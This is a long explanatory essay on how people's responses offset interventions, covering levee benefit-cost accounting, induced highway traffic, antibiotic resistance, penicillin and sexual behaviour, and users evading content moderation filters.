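The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which planned and built most of the federal works, knew that protection would change how people used the land. Under the 1936 Act, it could build a project only if the benefits exceeded the costs, and White examined how its engineers calculated this. They estimated the damage at each height of the river, multiplied it by the chance of the river reaching that height, and worked out how much of the damage the project would prevent. They could then add the gains from better use of the land. In one Texas valley, they expected farmers to switch from pasture to feed crops.

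Planners could count new activity behind a levee as a benefit. They calculated costs according to a 1939 circular letter from the Chief of Engineers' office, which included construction, land, interest, maintenance, lost taxes and any property the project destroyed, but not later flood damage to buildings the project had attracted.

Leaving this out was not necessarily a mistake. If engineers measured a levee's benefit by the rise in land values, their estimate would already account for the remaining flood risk, as long as buyers understood that risk and paid less because of it. But buyers won't pay less if they think the levee makes them completely safe or if they expect someone else to cover their losses, and by 1941 public grants and loans covered most of the serious losses.

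Forecasts of growth could introduce a larger error. White thought that engineers should allow for growth that was coming anyway, but complained that in several cases they had merely extended the population trend. In the example above, suppose that property behind the levee will reach $300 million. If all of that growth would have happened anyway, the levee saves $12 million a year, because it cuts average losses from $15 million to $3 million. If the levee caused all of the growth, it saves only $2 million a year, because losses would have been $5 million without it. An engineer who assumes the first case when the second is true overstates the saving sixfold, by crediting the levee with protecting houses that would not have been built there without it. Ignoring the growth would give an estimate of $4 million, which is closer to the true saving.

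Some projects had little margin for such errors. White cites one in New York State that the Corps recommended in 1941 with benefits 1.08 times its costs. If all of those benefits had come from preventing damage, an offset share of about 0.07 would have eliminated the surplus. A levee like the one in the example would reach that share with about 30% more property behind it.

The engineers could have foreseen this response. W. J. McGee had complained in 1891 that people, "with singular short-sightedness, rushed into" the path of floods, and the Corps expected in its own reports that protection would bring more intensive use of the land. The engineers' failure seems to have been that they counted what the newcomers would produce but not what a flood would cost them. White wanted both counted, and he noted that Congress had not made limits on further building a condition of federal protection.

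It is harder to accuse the engineers of that period of accounting for people's response to levees but underestimating it. White knew of no well-defined attempt to measure how protection changed urban land values, and Ding and colleagues did not compare building behind levees nationwide until almost eighty years later.

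## Why were highways widened on forecasts that left out new traffic?

The forecasts left out new traffic mostly because the standard method treated people's trips as fixed, and agencies kept using it that way after researchers had shown that new lanes bring more driving, which they call *induced travel*. Levee engineers in the 1940s had no measurements of how much development a levee attracts, but highway planners have had measurements of induced travel for about thirty years. In the long run, expanding a city's main highways by 10% seems to bring roughly 10% more traffic on them.

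### Where the extra traffic comes from

Congestion keeps some people off a road. When the road gets wider and faster, they begin to use it, starting with those who can change their habits quickly. Drivers switch from other routes, people who used to leave home early go back to travelling at rush hour, and some bus and train passengers start to drive. The economist Anthony Downs named this "triple convergence".

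Much of this traffic consists of existing trips that have moved from other routes or times of day. Kevin Heanue of the Federal Highway Administration, in the Transportation Research Board's *Highway Capacity Expansion and Induced Travel* (1998), describes what happened when the Zeeburger Tunnel opened in the Netherlands. Surveys and traffic counts two months later showed that 29% of commuters in the area had changed their route. Rush-hour trips rose by 16%, but trips just before and just after the rush hour fell by 8% and 11%. Over the whole day, people made only 5% more trips as drivers. Counting only rush-hour trips would have overstated the percentage increase about threefold.

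Other responses take longer and add more miles of driving. *Generated Traffic and Induced Travel* (Litman, 2025) gives the example of a family that wants to live within 40 minutes of downtown. A faster highway lets them consider suburbs further out, and developers then build there. Shops and employers may follow. As with levees, much of the long-run response comes from third parties.

Which responses matter depends on whether the concern is traffic or pollution. A driver who shifts a trip from 6 a.m. to 8 a.m. takes up some of the new rush-hour space but burns about as much fuel as before. A family that moves ten miles further out adds to both.

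### How the four-step model shuts it out

Most regional planners forecast traffic with a computer model that works in four steps. It divides the region into zones and estimates how many trips begin and end in each, from factors such as households, jobs and car ownership (trip generation). It then matches starting points with destinations to produce a table of trips between every pair of zones (trip distribution). Next it divides those trips between cars, buses and other modes (mode choice). Finally it assigns the cars to roads and reroutes them until no driver could save time by switching route (assignment).

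Suppose 10,000 people leave a suburb for work each morning. The model assigns 6,000 of them to downtown and 4,000 to offices nearby. Of the 6,000 going downtown, it assigns 1,000 to the bus and 5,000 to cars, with 3,000 on the highway and 2,000 on an older road. A planner then widens the highway in the model.

If the planner reruns only the last step, some cars will move over from the older road, but exactly 5,000 will still drive downtown because the table of trips is fixed. If the planner also feeds the new lane's faster travel times back into mode choice, some of the 1,000 bus passengers can start driving. Feeding them back into trip distribution lets some of the 4,000 local workers take jobs downtown. But the first step usually ignores travel times, so the total stays at 10,000. Planners also choose the number of houses in the suburb before running the model, and they often use the same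 number whether or not the road is built.

*Failing to Account for Induced Traffic, Even When the Public Demands It* (Litman, 2020) quotes researchers who found that many models now feed travel times back into mode choice, but few feed them back into the first two steps, which estimate how many trips people make and where they go, or into the assumptions about where people will live and work. The feedback also has to be repeated, because added traffic slows the road, which changes drivers' choices again. According to *Sensitivity Testing of Induced Highway Travel* (Rodier, Gibb and Zhang, 2025), a 2007 review found that most models in use repeated the feedback only once or twice, without documenting that the results had stabilised. More agencies have repeated the feedback properly since 2010.

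Heanue also pointed out that many models use a fixed share of each day's trips for rush hour. But congestion leads some people to travel earlier or later, and they return to rush hour when the road is widened. The models therefore overestimate rush-hour traffic on the old road and underestimate it on the widened one. Both errors exaggerate the time that the new lane will save.

### What highway planners knew

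The idea that new roads generate traffic is older than the interstate highways. In 1947, the year of an early federal plan for the network, R. E. Jorgensen published a paper in the proceedings of the Highway Research Board on how expressways divert traffic and generate new traffic. In 1962, Downs argued in "The Law of Peak-Hour Express-Way Congestion" that new capacity draws more vehicles to the road. A 1966 report for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program covered how to estimate "diverted and generated (induced) traffic".

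Many supporters of highways accepted that widening could induce traffic, but for decades they held that the amount was too small to matter. This was partly because highway planners once counted only additional trips as induced, and treated changes of route, mode and destination as separate matters that the model already handled. By that definition the response may well be small. Richard Dowling and Steven Colman surveyed households and found that people mostly respond to changes in congestion by altering their route or schedule. But the definition leaves out the traffic added by someone who makes the same number of trips and drives twice as far.

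By the mid-1990s official bodies had concluded that planners could not ignore induced traffic, the extra traffic that results from adding road capacity. SACTRA, a committee that advised the British government on trunk roads, reported in 1994 that a scheme's value could be "overestimated by the omission of even a small amount of induced traffic". In 1995 the Transportation Research Board, part of America's National Research Council, found that existing models did not adequately reflect how people respond to faster roads. According to the board's 1998 circular, supporters and opponents of highways had moved much closer together. More supporters accepted that new capacity changes travel and land use, and more opponents accepted that most growth in traffic has other causes.

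Gary Toth worked for New Jersey's transportation department for almost 34 years. He told Governing, for its article *Why the Concept of Induced Demand Is a Hard Sell*, that the agency's planning department was convinced that wider highways attract new traffic, but its design and engineering departments were not.

### How much traffic a new lane brings

As with levees, it is hard to tell whether new roads cause more driving, because governments may build roads where they expect people to drive more. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, addressed this problem with data on interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They estimated the percentage rise in driving for each 1% increase in lanes, which is called an elasticity.

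Comparing cities of similar size and geography gave an elasticity of 0.86. Comparing changes within each city over ten years, which removes any permanent differences between cities, gave 1.00. The preferred estimate, 1.03, used only the differences in lanes predicted by old maps of explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, railways in 1898 and the 1947 highway plan. All three help to predict where interstates run today, but the 1898 railways, for example, could hardly have been built in response to demand for driving a century later.

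The three methods are very different, so their rough agreement is good evidence, though the result is less exact than it looks. The 1947 plan by itself gives an elasticity of 1.10, the railways 1.03 and the explorers' routes 0.75. Duranton and Turner also tried to trace the extra traffic to its sources. They attributed 19% to 29% of it to trucks, 9% to 39% to more driving by households, 5% to 21% to people moving to the city, and at most 10% to drivers switching from other roads. These sources account for the whole increase only if each is at the top of its range. At the middle of the ranges they account for about two-thirds, so either the surveys missed some driving or the true elasticity is somewhat below 1.

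Estimates from other studies vary more. *Closing the Induced Vehicle Travel Gap Between Research and Practice*, a 2017 review by Ronald Milam and colleagues, found long-run elasticities from 0.29 to 1.1 and short-run elasticities of up to 0.68, as Schmitt reports in *The Science Is Clear*. If the aim is to reduce the number of cars per lane, the elasticity is almost the same as the offset share. The table shows this for a highway network with 10% more lanes.

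| Elasticity | Source | Extra traffic | Change in traffic per lane | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed-behaviour forecast | 0% | −9.1% | 0 |
| 0.29 | Bottom of Milam's range | 2.8% | −6.5% | 0.28 |
| 0.86 | Duranton and Turner, comparing cities | 8.5% | −1.3% | 0.85 |
| 1.03 | Duranton and Turner, old maps | 10.3% | +0.3% | 1.03 (backfire) |
| 1.1 | Top of Milam's range | 11.1% | +1.0% | 1.1 (backfire) |

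Traffic per lane is only a rough guide to delay, because removing a few cars from a nearly full road can speed up the rest a lot. Even so, no estimate in the range is close to the zero that a fixed table of trips implies.

Volker and Handy (2025), in *Review of the Travel Demand Model Benchmarking Method*, report that long-run estimates of the elasticity of traffic with respect to road capacity centre on about 1.0, reached within three to ten years. Litman cites some recent studies with different results, including one that found 1.2 in 545 European cities and one from 2024 that found only about 0.28 in American states. States may be the wrong unit of analysis because, as Duranton and Turner argued about an earlier study, a road in Buffalo has little effect on traffic in New York City.

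Individual roads differ even more, at least at first. Volker and Handy report short-run results for four projects in California. An extra carpool lane and new connecting ramps on Interstate 405 in Orange County increased lanes by 14% and traffic by 12%, an elasticity of 0.84. A fourth bore of the Caldecott Tunnel, near Oakland, doubled the lanes and increased traffic by only 15%, an elasticity of 0.15.

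### Five highway reviews in California

California requires agencies to assess a highway project's environmental effects before approving it. *Induced Vehicle Travel in the Environmental Review Process* (Volker, Lee and Handy, 2020) examined how five of these reviews dealt with induced travel. All five dated from roughly the previous twelve years, well after the Transportation Research Board's circular.

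Two of the reviews did not mention induced travel. Only two analysed it in detail, and they did so in replies to public comments rather than in the original analysis. Three estimated the extra driving. *Environmental Reviews Fail to Accurately Analyze Induced Vehicle Travel from Highway Expansion* (2021), the researchers' policy brief, reports that all three estimates were lower than the researchers' own, two of them by a factor of about ten or more.

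In its draft review of the widening of Interstate 405 in west Los Angeles, the agency ignored induced travel. After the public raised it, the agency discussed the idea in the final version but neither estimated the extra driving nor conceded that there might be any, researchers told Streetsblog San Francisco (*Freeway Expansion = Additional Driving*, 2021). The researchers estimated the extra driving at 87.8 million miles a year.

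That estimate comes from an online calculator that the researchers' centre built. It multiplies the percentage increase in a region's lane-miles by the region's total driving and by an elasticity from published studies. If people drive 8 billion miles a year on a region's 1,000 lane-miles, adding 10 lane-miles (1%) brings 80 million more miles of driving a year at an elasticity of 1.

So the study compared the agencies' forecasts with another forecast, not with counted traffic. A regional average could be badly wrong for one road, as the Caldecott Tunnel suggests. An expert panel's report for Caltrans (2020), California's highway agency, raised concerns about the accuracy of both the calculator and the travel models. The size of the gap in any one review is therefore uncertain. But a flaw in the calculator can't excuse the two reviews that never mentioned induced travel, since their profession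 had been publishing on it for decades.

### How highway agencies reply

Agencies often say that their models already include the extra driving. Heanue argued in the 1998 circular that the models could handle most responses. Distribution models can predict longer trips, mode-choice models can predict a shift to driving, and other models or panels of experts can predict changes in land use. This is possible if planners link all the parts together, but often they don't. Volker and Handy found that "effectively no" travel model now in use in California meets the state's own criteria for estimating induced travel from a single project. They also cite a study of three regional models, in which leaving out changes in land use exaggerated the time saved by as much as 236%.

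Planners of a toll lane on Interstate 680, east of San Francisco, accepted that their model predicted too little new driving. They adjusted it to match the calculator's result for a hypothetical 6.4-mile free lane, then used it to forecast their own project. For the largest version, with about 7.5 miles of toll lane, the adjusted model predicted 102,985 extra miles of driving a day, about 35% less than the roughly 159,000 the calculator would give for a free lane of that length. The planners justified the lower figure by saying that tolls would keep the lane to about 1,650 vehicles an hour, while a free lane can carry more than 2,000. Volker and Handy reply that carpool and toll lanes have brought as much traffic as free ones. Their evidence includes the four projects above, but that comparison is weak because the only purely free lanes were in the Caldecott Tunnel. Both sides now accepted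 that drivers would respond to a new lane, and disagreed about how much.

Another reply is that traffic grows mainly because of growth in population, jobs and incomes. Heanue compared widening roads in a growing city to buying bigger shoes for a growing child. He tested the argument on Milwaukee, where driving increased by more than 150% between 1963 and 1991. The population grew by only about 9%, but households and jobs rose by about half, and registered vehicles more than doubled. Using three elasticities from the literature, he attributed between 6% and 22% of the growth in driving to new road capacity.

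Heanue was probably right about the causes of traffic growth, and Duranton and Turner's figures support him. In the average metropolitan area they studied, interstate lanes increased by 12% between 1983 and 2003, while traffic on them roughly doubled. With an elasticity of 1, traffic would still have grown by about 83% without the new lanes, but traffic per lane would have ended up the same either way. Whether a new lane relieves congestion depends on how much traffic it adds compared with the space it adds, and the share of past growth that came from roads is a poor guide to that. One of Heanue's three elasticities, for Californian state highways, was 0.9. If that is right, new traffic cancels about nine-tenths of the fall in traffic per lane that new lanes would otherwise bring.

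According to SSTI, an American transport-policy group, the country's urban freeway lanes increased by 63% between 1990 and 2017, more than the 46% growth in its urban population.

Some agencies say instead that research on whole cities doesn't apply to their road. Staff at Los Angeles Metro, for example, have said that most of their projects don't affect driving because they only fix places that are already congested. Handy and her colleagues told Streetsblog San Francisco in 2021 that such places usually have the most induced travel, because a new lane saves the most time there. By 2025 Volker and Handy were less sure, noting limited evidence that the elasticity might be lower in very congested cities and calling the research inconclusive. This uncertainty is a good reason for an agency to publish a range of estimates rather than assume no induced travel.

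The best reply is that the added trips have value, because people make them by choice, just as drivers of efficient cars choose to drive extra miles. Eric Beshers, commenting on the papers in the 1998 circular, pointed out that a road may still be worth building if it attracts many new drivers, and that counting those drivers can even raise the estimated benefits.

The net benefit of new trips depends on how much they slow other drivers. Suppose that 10,000 people drive a congested road each day and the trip takes 30 minutes. A forecast that assumes fixed traffic puts the trip at 20 minutes after widening, which would save 100,000 minutes a day. But 2,000 more people start to drive, and the trip takes 27 minutes. The original drivers save 3 minutes each, or 30,000 minutes in all. The new drivers gain less than 3 minutes each, because they did not think the trip worth making when it took 30.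 Some would have driven at 29 minutes and others only at 27, so their average gain is about 1.5 minutes, or 3,000 minutes in all. The total benefit is 33,000 minutes, a third of the forecast, because the new trips add 3,000 minutes of benefit but reduce the original drivers' saving by 70,000.

The balance is better where a road stays free-flowing after the new drivers arrive, because they slow nobody down. Mark Hansen of the University of California, Berkeley, makes this point in the circular, and observes that supporters of roads could have defended the extra trips as a sign of a stronger economy or of more families able to own a house in the suburbs. They mostly claimed instead that nearly all the benefit came from less congestion for "an essentially fixed quantity of traffic", and an agency that forecasts no new trips can't count their value as a benefit.

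The new trips also harm people who aren't driving. In 2019 a California legislator proposed using money from the state's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund to add lanes to its two main north-south highways, arguing that less congestion would lower emissions. The bill failed, according to the UC Davis Institute of Transportation Studies' *We Can, and Should, Account for the Consequences of Expanding Highways*. If traffic grows in proportion to the lanes, there are eventually more cars moving no faster than before, so spending the money this way would have increased emissions.

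## Was antibiotic resistance overlooked, or foreseen and not acted on?

Researchers foresaw resistance almost as soon as they had antibiotics, but for decades most doctors, drug companies and regulators did little to slow it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of it in December 1945, about four years after doctors first gave the drug to patients. Bacteriologists had already watched microbes become resistant to penicillin in the laboratory, so they could not argue that the problem was too small to matter, as highway planners could about induced travel.

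### How a drug selects for resistance

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and 100 of them happen to carry a mutation that protects them from a drug. A course of treatment kills all but one in a million of the others, leaving about 1,000. The resistant share has risen from one in ten million to one in eleven. The patient's immune system usually kills both kinds. But if the survivors multiply again, or infect someone else, and a doctor uses the same drug, nearly every bacterium left after the second course will be resistant.

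Antibiotics also reach harmless bacteria in the gut and throat. In the early 1960s researchers in Japan showed that bacteria can pass resistance genes to each other, even across species. So someone who takes an antibiotic for a cold, which is viral, gets no benefit and may still breed resistance.

The direct effect of antibiotics is very large. *The future of antibiotics* conservatively estimates that they save about 25 of every 100 patients who catch pneumonia outside hospital, and 75 of every 100 with endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. If one endocarditis case in six resisted the only drug available, the drug would save about 62 of every 100 patients instead of 75, an offset share of 0.17. If every case resisted it, the offset share would be 1. Resistance alone will rarely cause backfire, because a patient whose infection no drug can treat is usually about as badly off as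 patients were before antibiotics.

Selection for resistance would happen even if everyone used antibiotics perfectly, but people speed it up. Doctors prescribe antibiotics just in case, often for coughs and colds that turn out to be viral. Patients ask for them or, where shops sell them without a prescription, treat themselves. Since the early 1950s farmers have also fed antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Shetty (2026) points out in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* that dirty water and poor sanitation make the problem worse. They spread infections, including resistant ones, to people who may never have misused an antibiotic.

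### What Fleming warned about

In his 1945 Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming said that it was "not difficult" to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to too little penicillin to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a Mr X, who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little of it. The surviving streptococci become resistant and infect Mrs X, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works.

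Fleming foresaw both bacterial resistance and a human response to penicillin, self-medication. He worried that ignorant people would take too little of it without seeing a doctor, so his moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough." He did not warn in the lecture that doctors might prescribe full doses to people who didn't need them, which became a large part of the problem.

Fleming may also have predicted in a 1936 lecture that doctors would overuse penicillin and bacteria would become resistant. Bill Frankland, a former student of his, recalled this in an interview published by Imperial College London. He was speaking decades later, so Fleming's Nobel lecture is much better evidence of what Fleming thought at the time.

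The press was more interested in cures than in resistance. In 1943 the *New York Journal-American* successfully pleaded for enough penicillin to save a two-year-old girl with blood poisoning, and it won a Pulitzer Prize for the story. Time's *20th Century Seer* (1944) describes the nation watching one "hopeless" case after another recover, and says penicillin was already "big business". By 1953 Time was reporting that American doctors saw resistant strains emerging everywhere.

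### What doctors, companies and regulators did

The British bacteriologist Mary Barber reported infections with penicillin-resistant staphylococci in 1947. A year later she complained that doctors were using the drug indiscriminately, especially to prevent infections. In 1954 the American physicians Allen Hussar and Howard Holley rejected the excuse that patients demanded penicillin, arguing that patients had learned to expect it from doctors who gave it to everyone. That year the British doctor Lindsey Batten warned that medicine might run out of effective antibiotics. Zimmer (2016) writes that Batten and others like him were right and were ignored.

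Drug companies responded to resistance mainly by selling new drugs, and resistance to an old drug was a reason to buy a new one. Tetracyclines and chloramphenicol arrived in the late 1940s, erythromycin and its relatives in the 1950s, and methicillin, which worked on penicillin-resistant staphylococci, around 1960. Poupard's (2015) review of *The Antibiotic Era*, a book by the physician-historian Scott Podolsky, describes "extreme and extensive marketing" of these drugs and the difficulties of the reformers who tried to counter it.

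Relying on new drugs was reasonable for a while. According to *The Production of Antibiotics Must Be Reoriented*, there was little incentive to cut unnecessary use in the 1950s and 1960s because so many new antibiotics were on the way. But researchers identified methicillin-resistant staphylococci in 1961, almost as soon as doctors had begun using methicillin. The discovery of new antibiotics later slowed, and most of the large companies closed their antibiotic research departments.

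International bodies were slow to act. The World Health Organization convened experts in 1959, but they got stuck on how to define resistance in the laboratory. In 1981, 147 scientists from 27 countries signed a statement calling antibiotic misuse a worldwide public-health problem. Even then, the US government cut the staff of its National Center for Infectious Diseases by 15% between 1985 and 1988.

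Norway shows that a regulator could have done more. Under the country's "need clause", its drug agency could refuse a safe and effective new medicine if existing ones already met the need. *Less Is More*, a history of the policy, describes how officials and their expert advisers often cited resistance as a reason to keep new antibiotics off the market.

### Why the warnings changed so little

Suppose that 100 people come to a doctor with a bad cough, and five of them have bacterial pneumonia, but the doctor can't tell which five. If antibiotics save a quarter of the pneumonia patients, treating all 100 people saves about one life, but it also gives the other 95 a drug that doesn't help them and exposes their bacteria to it. The doctor and the patient benefit now, while any resistance that results harms other people later. The doctor may well hear about a patient who died without treatment,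 but will probably never meet the stranger who catches a resistant infection.

Calling this prescribing irrational therefore misses the point, though a quick test that identified the five would change the calculation. The groups that could cut antibiotic use also have different interests. Boston Review's *The Antibiotic Era*, another essay on Podolsky's book, objects that the word "stewardship" lumps together doctors, farmers, hospitals and drug companies and hides their conflicts.

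The best explanation for the underweighting of antibiotic resistance is that people knew about it but left it out of their decisions. Failure to foresee it fits worst, because specialists knew about it by 1945 and the general press was reporting it by 1953. Doctors weighed a drug's benefit to a patient against its side effects in that patient, and regulators outside Norway mostly asked whether a drug was safe and, later, whether it worked.

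Some experts took resistance into account but underestimated it because they expected new drugs to replace the old ones indefinitely. That expectation was reasonable in 1955 but had become a poor guess by the 1990s. A doctor who correctly predicts resistance and prescribes antibiotics anyway has made no forecasting error, so better forecasts would not have changed that doctor's behaviour much.

### How much resistance there is now

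WHO's most recent global surveillance report, published in October 2025, draws on data from more than 100 countries. About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, according to EMPHNET's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the combinations of microbe and drug that WHO monitors, typically by 5% to 15% a year. The one-in-six figure may overstate resistance among ordinary infections, since doctors are more likely to send a sample to a laboratory if the patient is very ill or the first drug has failed.

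*Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia* reports an estimate that resistant infections played a part in 4.71 million deaths in 2021, and that resistance itself caused 1.14 million of them. The smaller number is the better measure of the harm done by the bacteria's response, because it counts only patients who would have lived if the same infection had been treatable.

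WHO forecasts 39 million deaths from drug-resistant infections between now and 2050, or roughly 1.6 million a year, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). The present toll is also uncertain. A study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries found that resistance accounted for far more of the deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested, perhaps twice as many, according to Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*.

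Governments now acknowledge the problem, but few have fully acted on their plans to tackle it. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries told WHO they had a plan in 2026, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries had both funded their plan and fully carried it out. Only 36% had a national laboratory equipped to test for resistance in the full set of bacteria and fungi that WHO selected.

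### What using fewer antibiotics has achieved

Resistance to an antibiotic can fall when people use less of it. In the early 1990s, Finnish doctors prescribed about 40% less erythromycin and related antibiotics. Seppälä and colleagues reported in 1997 that the share of group A streptococci resistant to erythromycin fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996. The study had no comparison country, so some of the fall may have had other causes, but its timing is consistent with the drop in prescribing.

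Denmark got a bigger result on farms. It banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995, and by 2000 resistance to that family of drugs in one gut bacterium from chickens had fallen from 73% to 6%, according to Aarestrup and colleagues (2001). In pigs, resistance hardly changed until farmers also used less of a second drug, tylosin. The pigs' bacteria carried the genes for resistance to both drugs together, so using either drug sustained resistance to both.

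People can respond to a ban in ways that weaken it. After the Swann report of 1969, Britain stopped farmers from using medically important antibiotics such as penicillin to promote growth. But vets could still prescribe the same drugs as treatment, and overprescribing limited the ban's effect. The European Union banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 2006, and a further ban on preventive treatment of groups of farm animals was due to take effect in 2022 (Kirchhelle 2018, *Isolationism won't help us curb antibiotic resistance*). Yet *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030*, which reviews the EU's progress between 2019 and 2025, finds that its targets were still largely unmet.

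It is less clear how many lives such cuts save. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared antibiotic use with resistance in more than 30 million bacterial samples from 114 countries. They estimated that if people used 10% fewer antibiotics, resistance would cause about 38,000 fewer deaths a year. That is about 3% of the 1.14 million deaths caused by resistance, and 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease.

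The estimate relies on differences between countries, which may have other causes, and too little of the data came from poor countries. But if it is roughly right, cutting antibiotic use is worthwhile mainly where people don't need the drugs. In sub-Saharan Africa, where many people can't get antibiotics at all, the same 10% cut would avoid only 0.34% of deaths from bacterial disease, and a clumsy restriction could easily cause more deaths than the cut would prevent.

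### Did penicillin change sexual behaviour?

Penicillin may also have changed behaviour in a way unrelated to resistance. Syphilis killed about 20,000 Americans in 1939, and penicillin made it curable with a single dose. The economist Andrew Francis argued in a 2013 study that people then had more risky sex because it had become less dangerous. This would be risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes go faster.

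Francis used state and federal health records from the 1930s to the 1970s, according to Emory University's account of the study (Clark, 2013). No survey had tracked sexual behaviour over that period, so he used three substitutes: gonorrhoea cases, the ratio of births outside marriage to births within it, and teenagers' share of births. He ran regressions to test whether these rose after syphilis collapsed in each state. The two birth measures rose within about three years, according to BMJ's *Was the “sexual revolution” triggered by the decline of syphilis?* (2013). This was well before the contraceptive pill, the usual explanation for the sexual revolution, could have had much effect.

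The timing is suggestive, but the measures are poor. Teenagers' share of births can rise because they marry younger or because older women have fewer babies. Gonorrhoea at first kept falling from its wartime peak, which doesn't fit the theory neatly, although penicillin also cured gonorrhoea and could have hidden an increase in risky sex. Francis got the idea while looking at old gonorrhoea rates (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013), so a later rise in gonorrhoea is not an independent test of it. Penicillin also reached every state at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to separate from other changes in the 1950s.

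Even if Francis is right, the behavioural response did little to reduce penicillin's success against syphilis. New cases fell by 95% between 1947 and 1957, and that figure already includes the effect of any extra risks people took. If penicillin caused the whole fall, the offset share for syphilis was at most about 0.05, because penicillin could not have prevented more than 100% of cases. Any larger harm would have come from other outcomes, such as gonorrhoea or unwanted pregnancies, which a forecast of syphilis cases would not include.

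A few doctors expected this response. In the 1950s the Spanish physician Eduardo Martinez Alonso complained that "one can almost sin with impunity", though this was a moral judgement, not an estimate. The question came up again in the late 1990s, when effective HIV drugs arrived and researchers in Amsterdam, London and Montreal found gay and bisexual men taking more sexual risks. The Amsterdam researchers blamed the drugs, while the others leaned towards different causes. *HAART and STDs*, a later economics paper, attributes much of the return of syphilis around 2000 to the HIV drug combination (HAART), partly because both infected and uninfected people had less reason to be careful.

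## How do users adjust to content moderation tools, and did the designers expect it?

Users quickly find ways around tools that detect particular words, but they respond much less to some other kinds of moderation. After Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, the members who stayed on the site used far less hate speech and did not spread it to other forums. Platforms evidently expect some evasion, since they keep changing their tools, but they mostly leave it out of the figures they publish.

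The posts a filter misses stay up for others to copy, somewhat as the bacteria that survive an antibiotic go on to multiply. Unlike bacteria, users can also read the rules and plan ahead.

| Tool | How it works | What a fixed-behaviour forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword or hashtag block | Hides or refuses posts with listed terms | People go on using those terms |
| File matching | Compares uploads with a database of banned images and videos | People go on posting the same files |
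| Trained classifier | Scores posts by their likeness to examples that moderators have labelled | Future posts resemble the examples |
| Warning label | Marks claims that fact-checkers dispute | Readers judge unlabelled claims as before |
| Ban | Closes an account or a whole forum | Members stop instead of moving |

The designers of file matching clearly expected users to adjust. They usually make the comparison loose enough to recognise a file after small changes, which would be pointless if everyone posted exact copies. But matching still can't recognise new material.

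### Instagram's blocked hashtags

In April 2012 Instagram banned content that promotes eating disorders or self-harm. It stopped returning search results for hashtags such as "proanorexia" and threatened to disable offending accounts, according to The Next Web's *Instagram restricts 'thinspiration' hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012). HuffPost's *Instagram Bans 'Thinspo'* predicted that the restriction would remove more than 30,000 images then tagged "thinspo", short for "thinspiration". This forecast treats behaviour as fixed, because it assumes that the posts counted under a tag will disappear with the tag.

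Instagram's own stated aim, as quoted by GMA News, was only to promote "a positive and healthy community". It also asked users to report anything they came across, so it was not relying on blocked searches alone.

In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had responded to Instagram's restrictions on tags by changing the spellings, which grew more elaborate over time. Communities using these spellings had 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that their posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than those of the wider eating-disorder community. Its headline also claims that banning words "makes it worse".

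The evidence doesn't establish that the restrictions backfired. People who learn a new spelling of a tag are probably the most committed members, and they might have posted more extreme material under any tag. To show that the restrictions backfired, researchers would need to know how much of this material vulnerable people would have seen without them. Someone who searched for an old tag out of curiosity and found nothing may have been better off, and a comparison of posts would miss that benefit.

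Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later began to avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether. Blocking more words doesn't catch these posts, although newcomers also find them harder to discover. Using language models in place of human readers, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that disguising a message also limits its audience, because the heavier the disguise, the fewer readers can work out what the message means.

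Instagram could have foreseen the changed spellings, because email spammers had been altering words to get past filters for years. It is harder to say whether Instagram underweighted them, since its announcement did not estimate what the restrictions would achieve.

Some evasion does no harm. According to Instagram's *Changes We’re Making to Do More*, outside experts told the company during its 2019 rules review that people who talk online about their own self-harm often find support that way. Disguising a word to ask for help shouldn't count towards the offset share. The Georgia Tech researchers proposed leaving the tags searchable but adding links to help organisations and suggesting search terms related to recovery. Users would then have less reason to invent new tags, though the old material would remain easy to find.

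### Why last month's accuracy is a forecast

Classifiers are harder to evade than word lists because they can use the whole post. Developers usually train a classifier on some of the posts that moderators have labelled and test it on the rest. If it catches 90% of the abusive posts in the test, that result describes old posts. Someone who uses it to predict how many abusive posts the classifier will catch next month is making a fixed-behaviour forecast if they assume that users will keep writing the same way.

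Suppose people write 10,000 abusive posts a month, and a classifier catches 9,000 of them. Users then reword 3,000 of the posts, and the classifier catches only 40% of those. It now catches 7,500 posts in all, 6,300 unchanged and 1,200 reworded. The rewording has removed a sixth of the classifier's direct effect.

The platform may not notice. If moderators see only the posts that the classifier flags or that users report, few of the disguised posts will reach them or get into the next test. The classifier could still score close to 90% on that test while catching 75% of the posts it is meant to catch.

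Some of this decay would happen anyway, because slang changes and new topics come up. But the same amount of change causes more decay when users are trying to evade moderation, because they keep whatever wording gets through.

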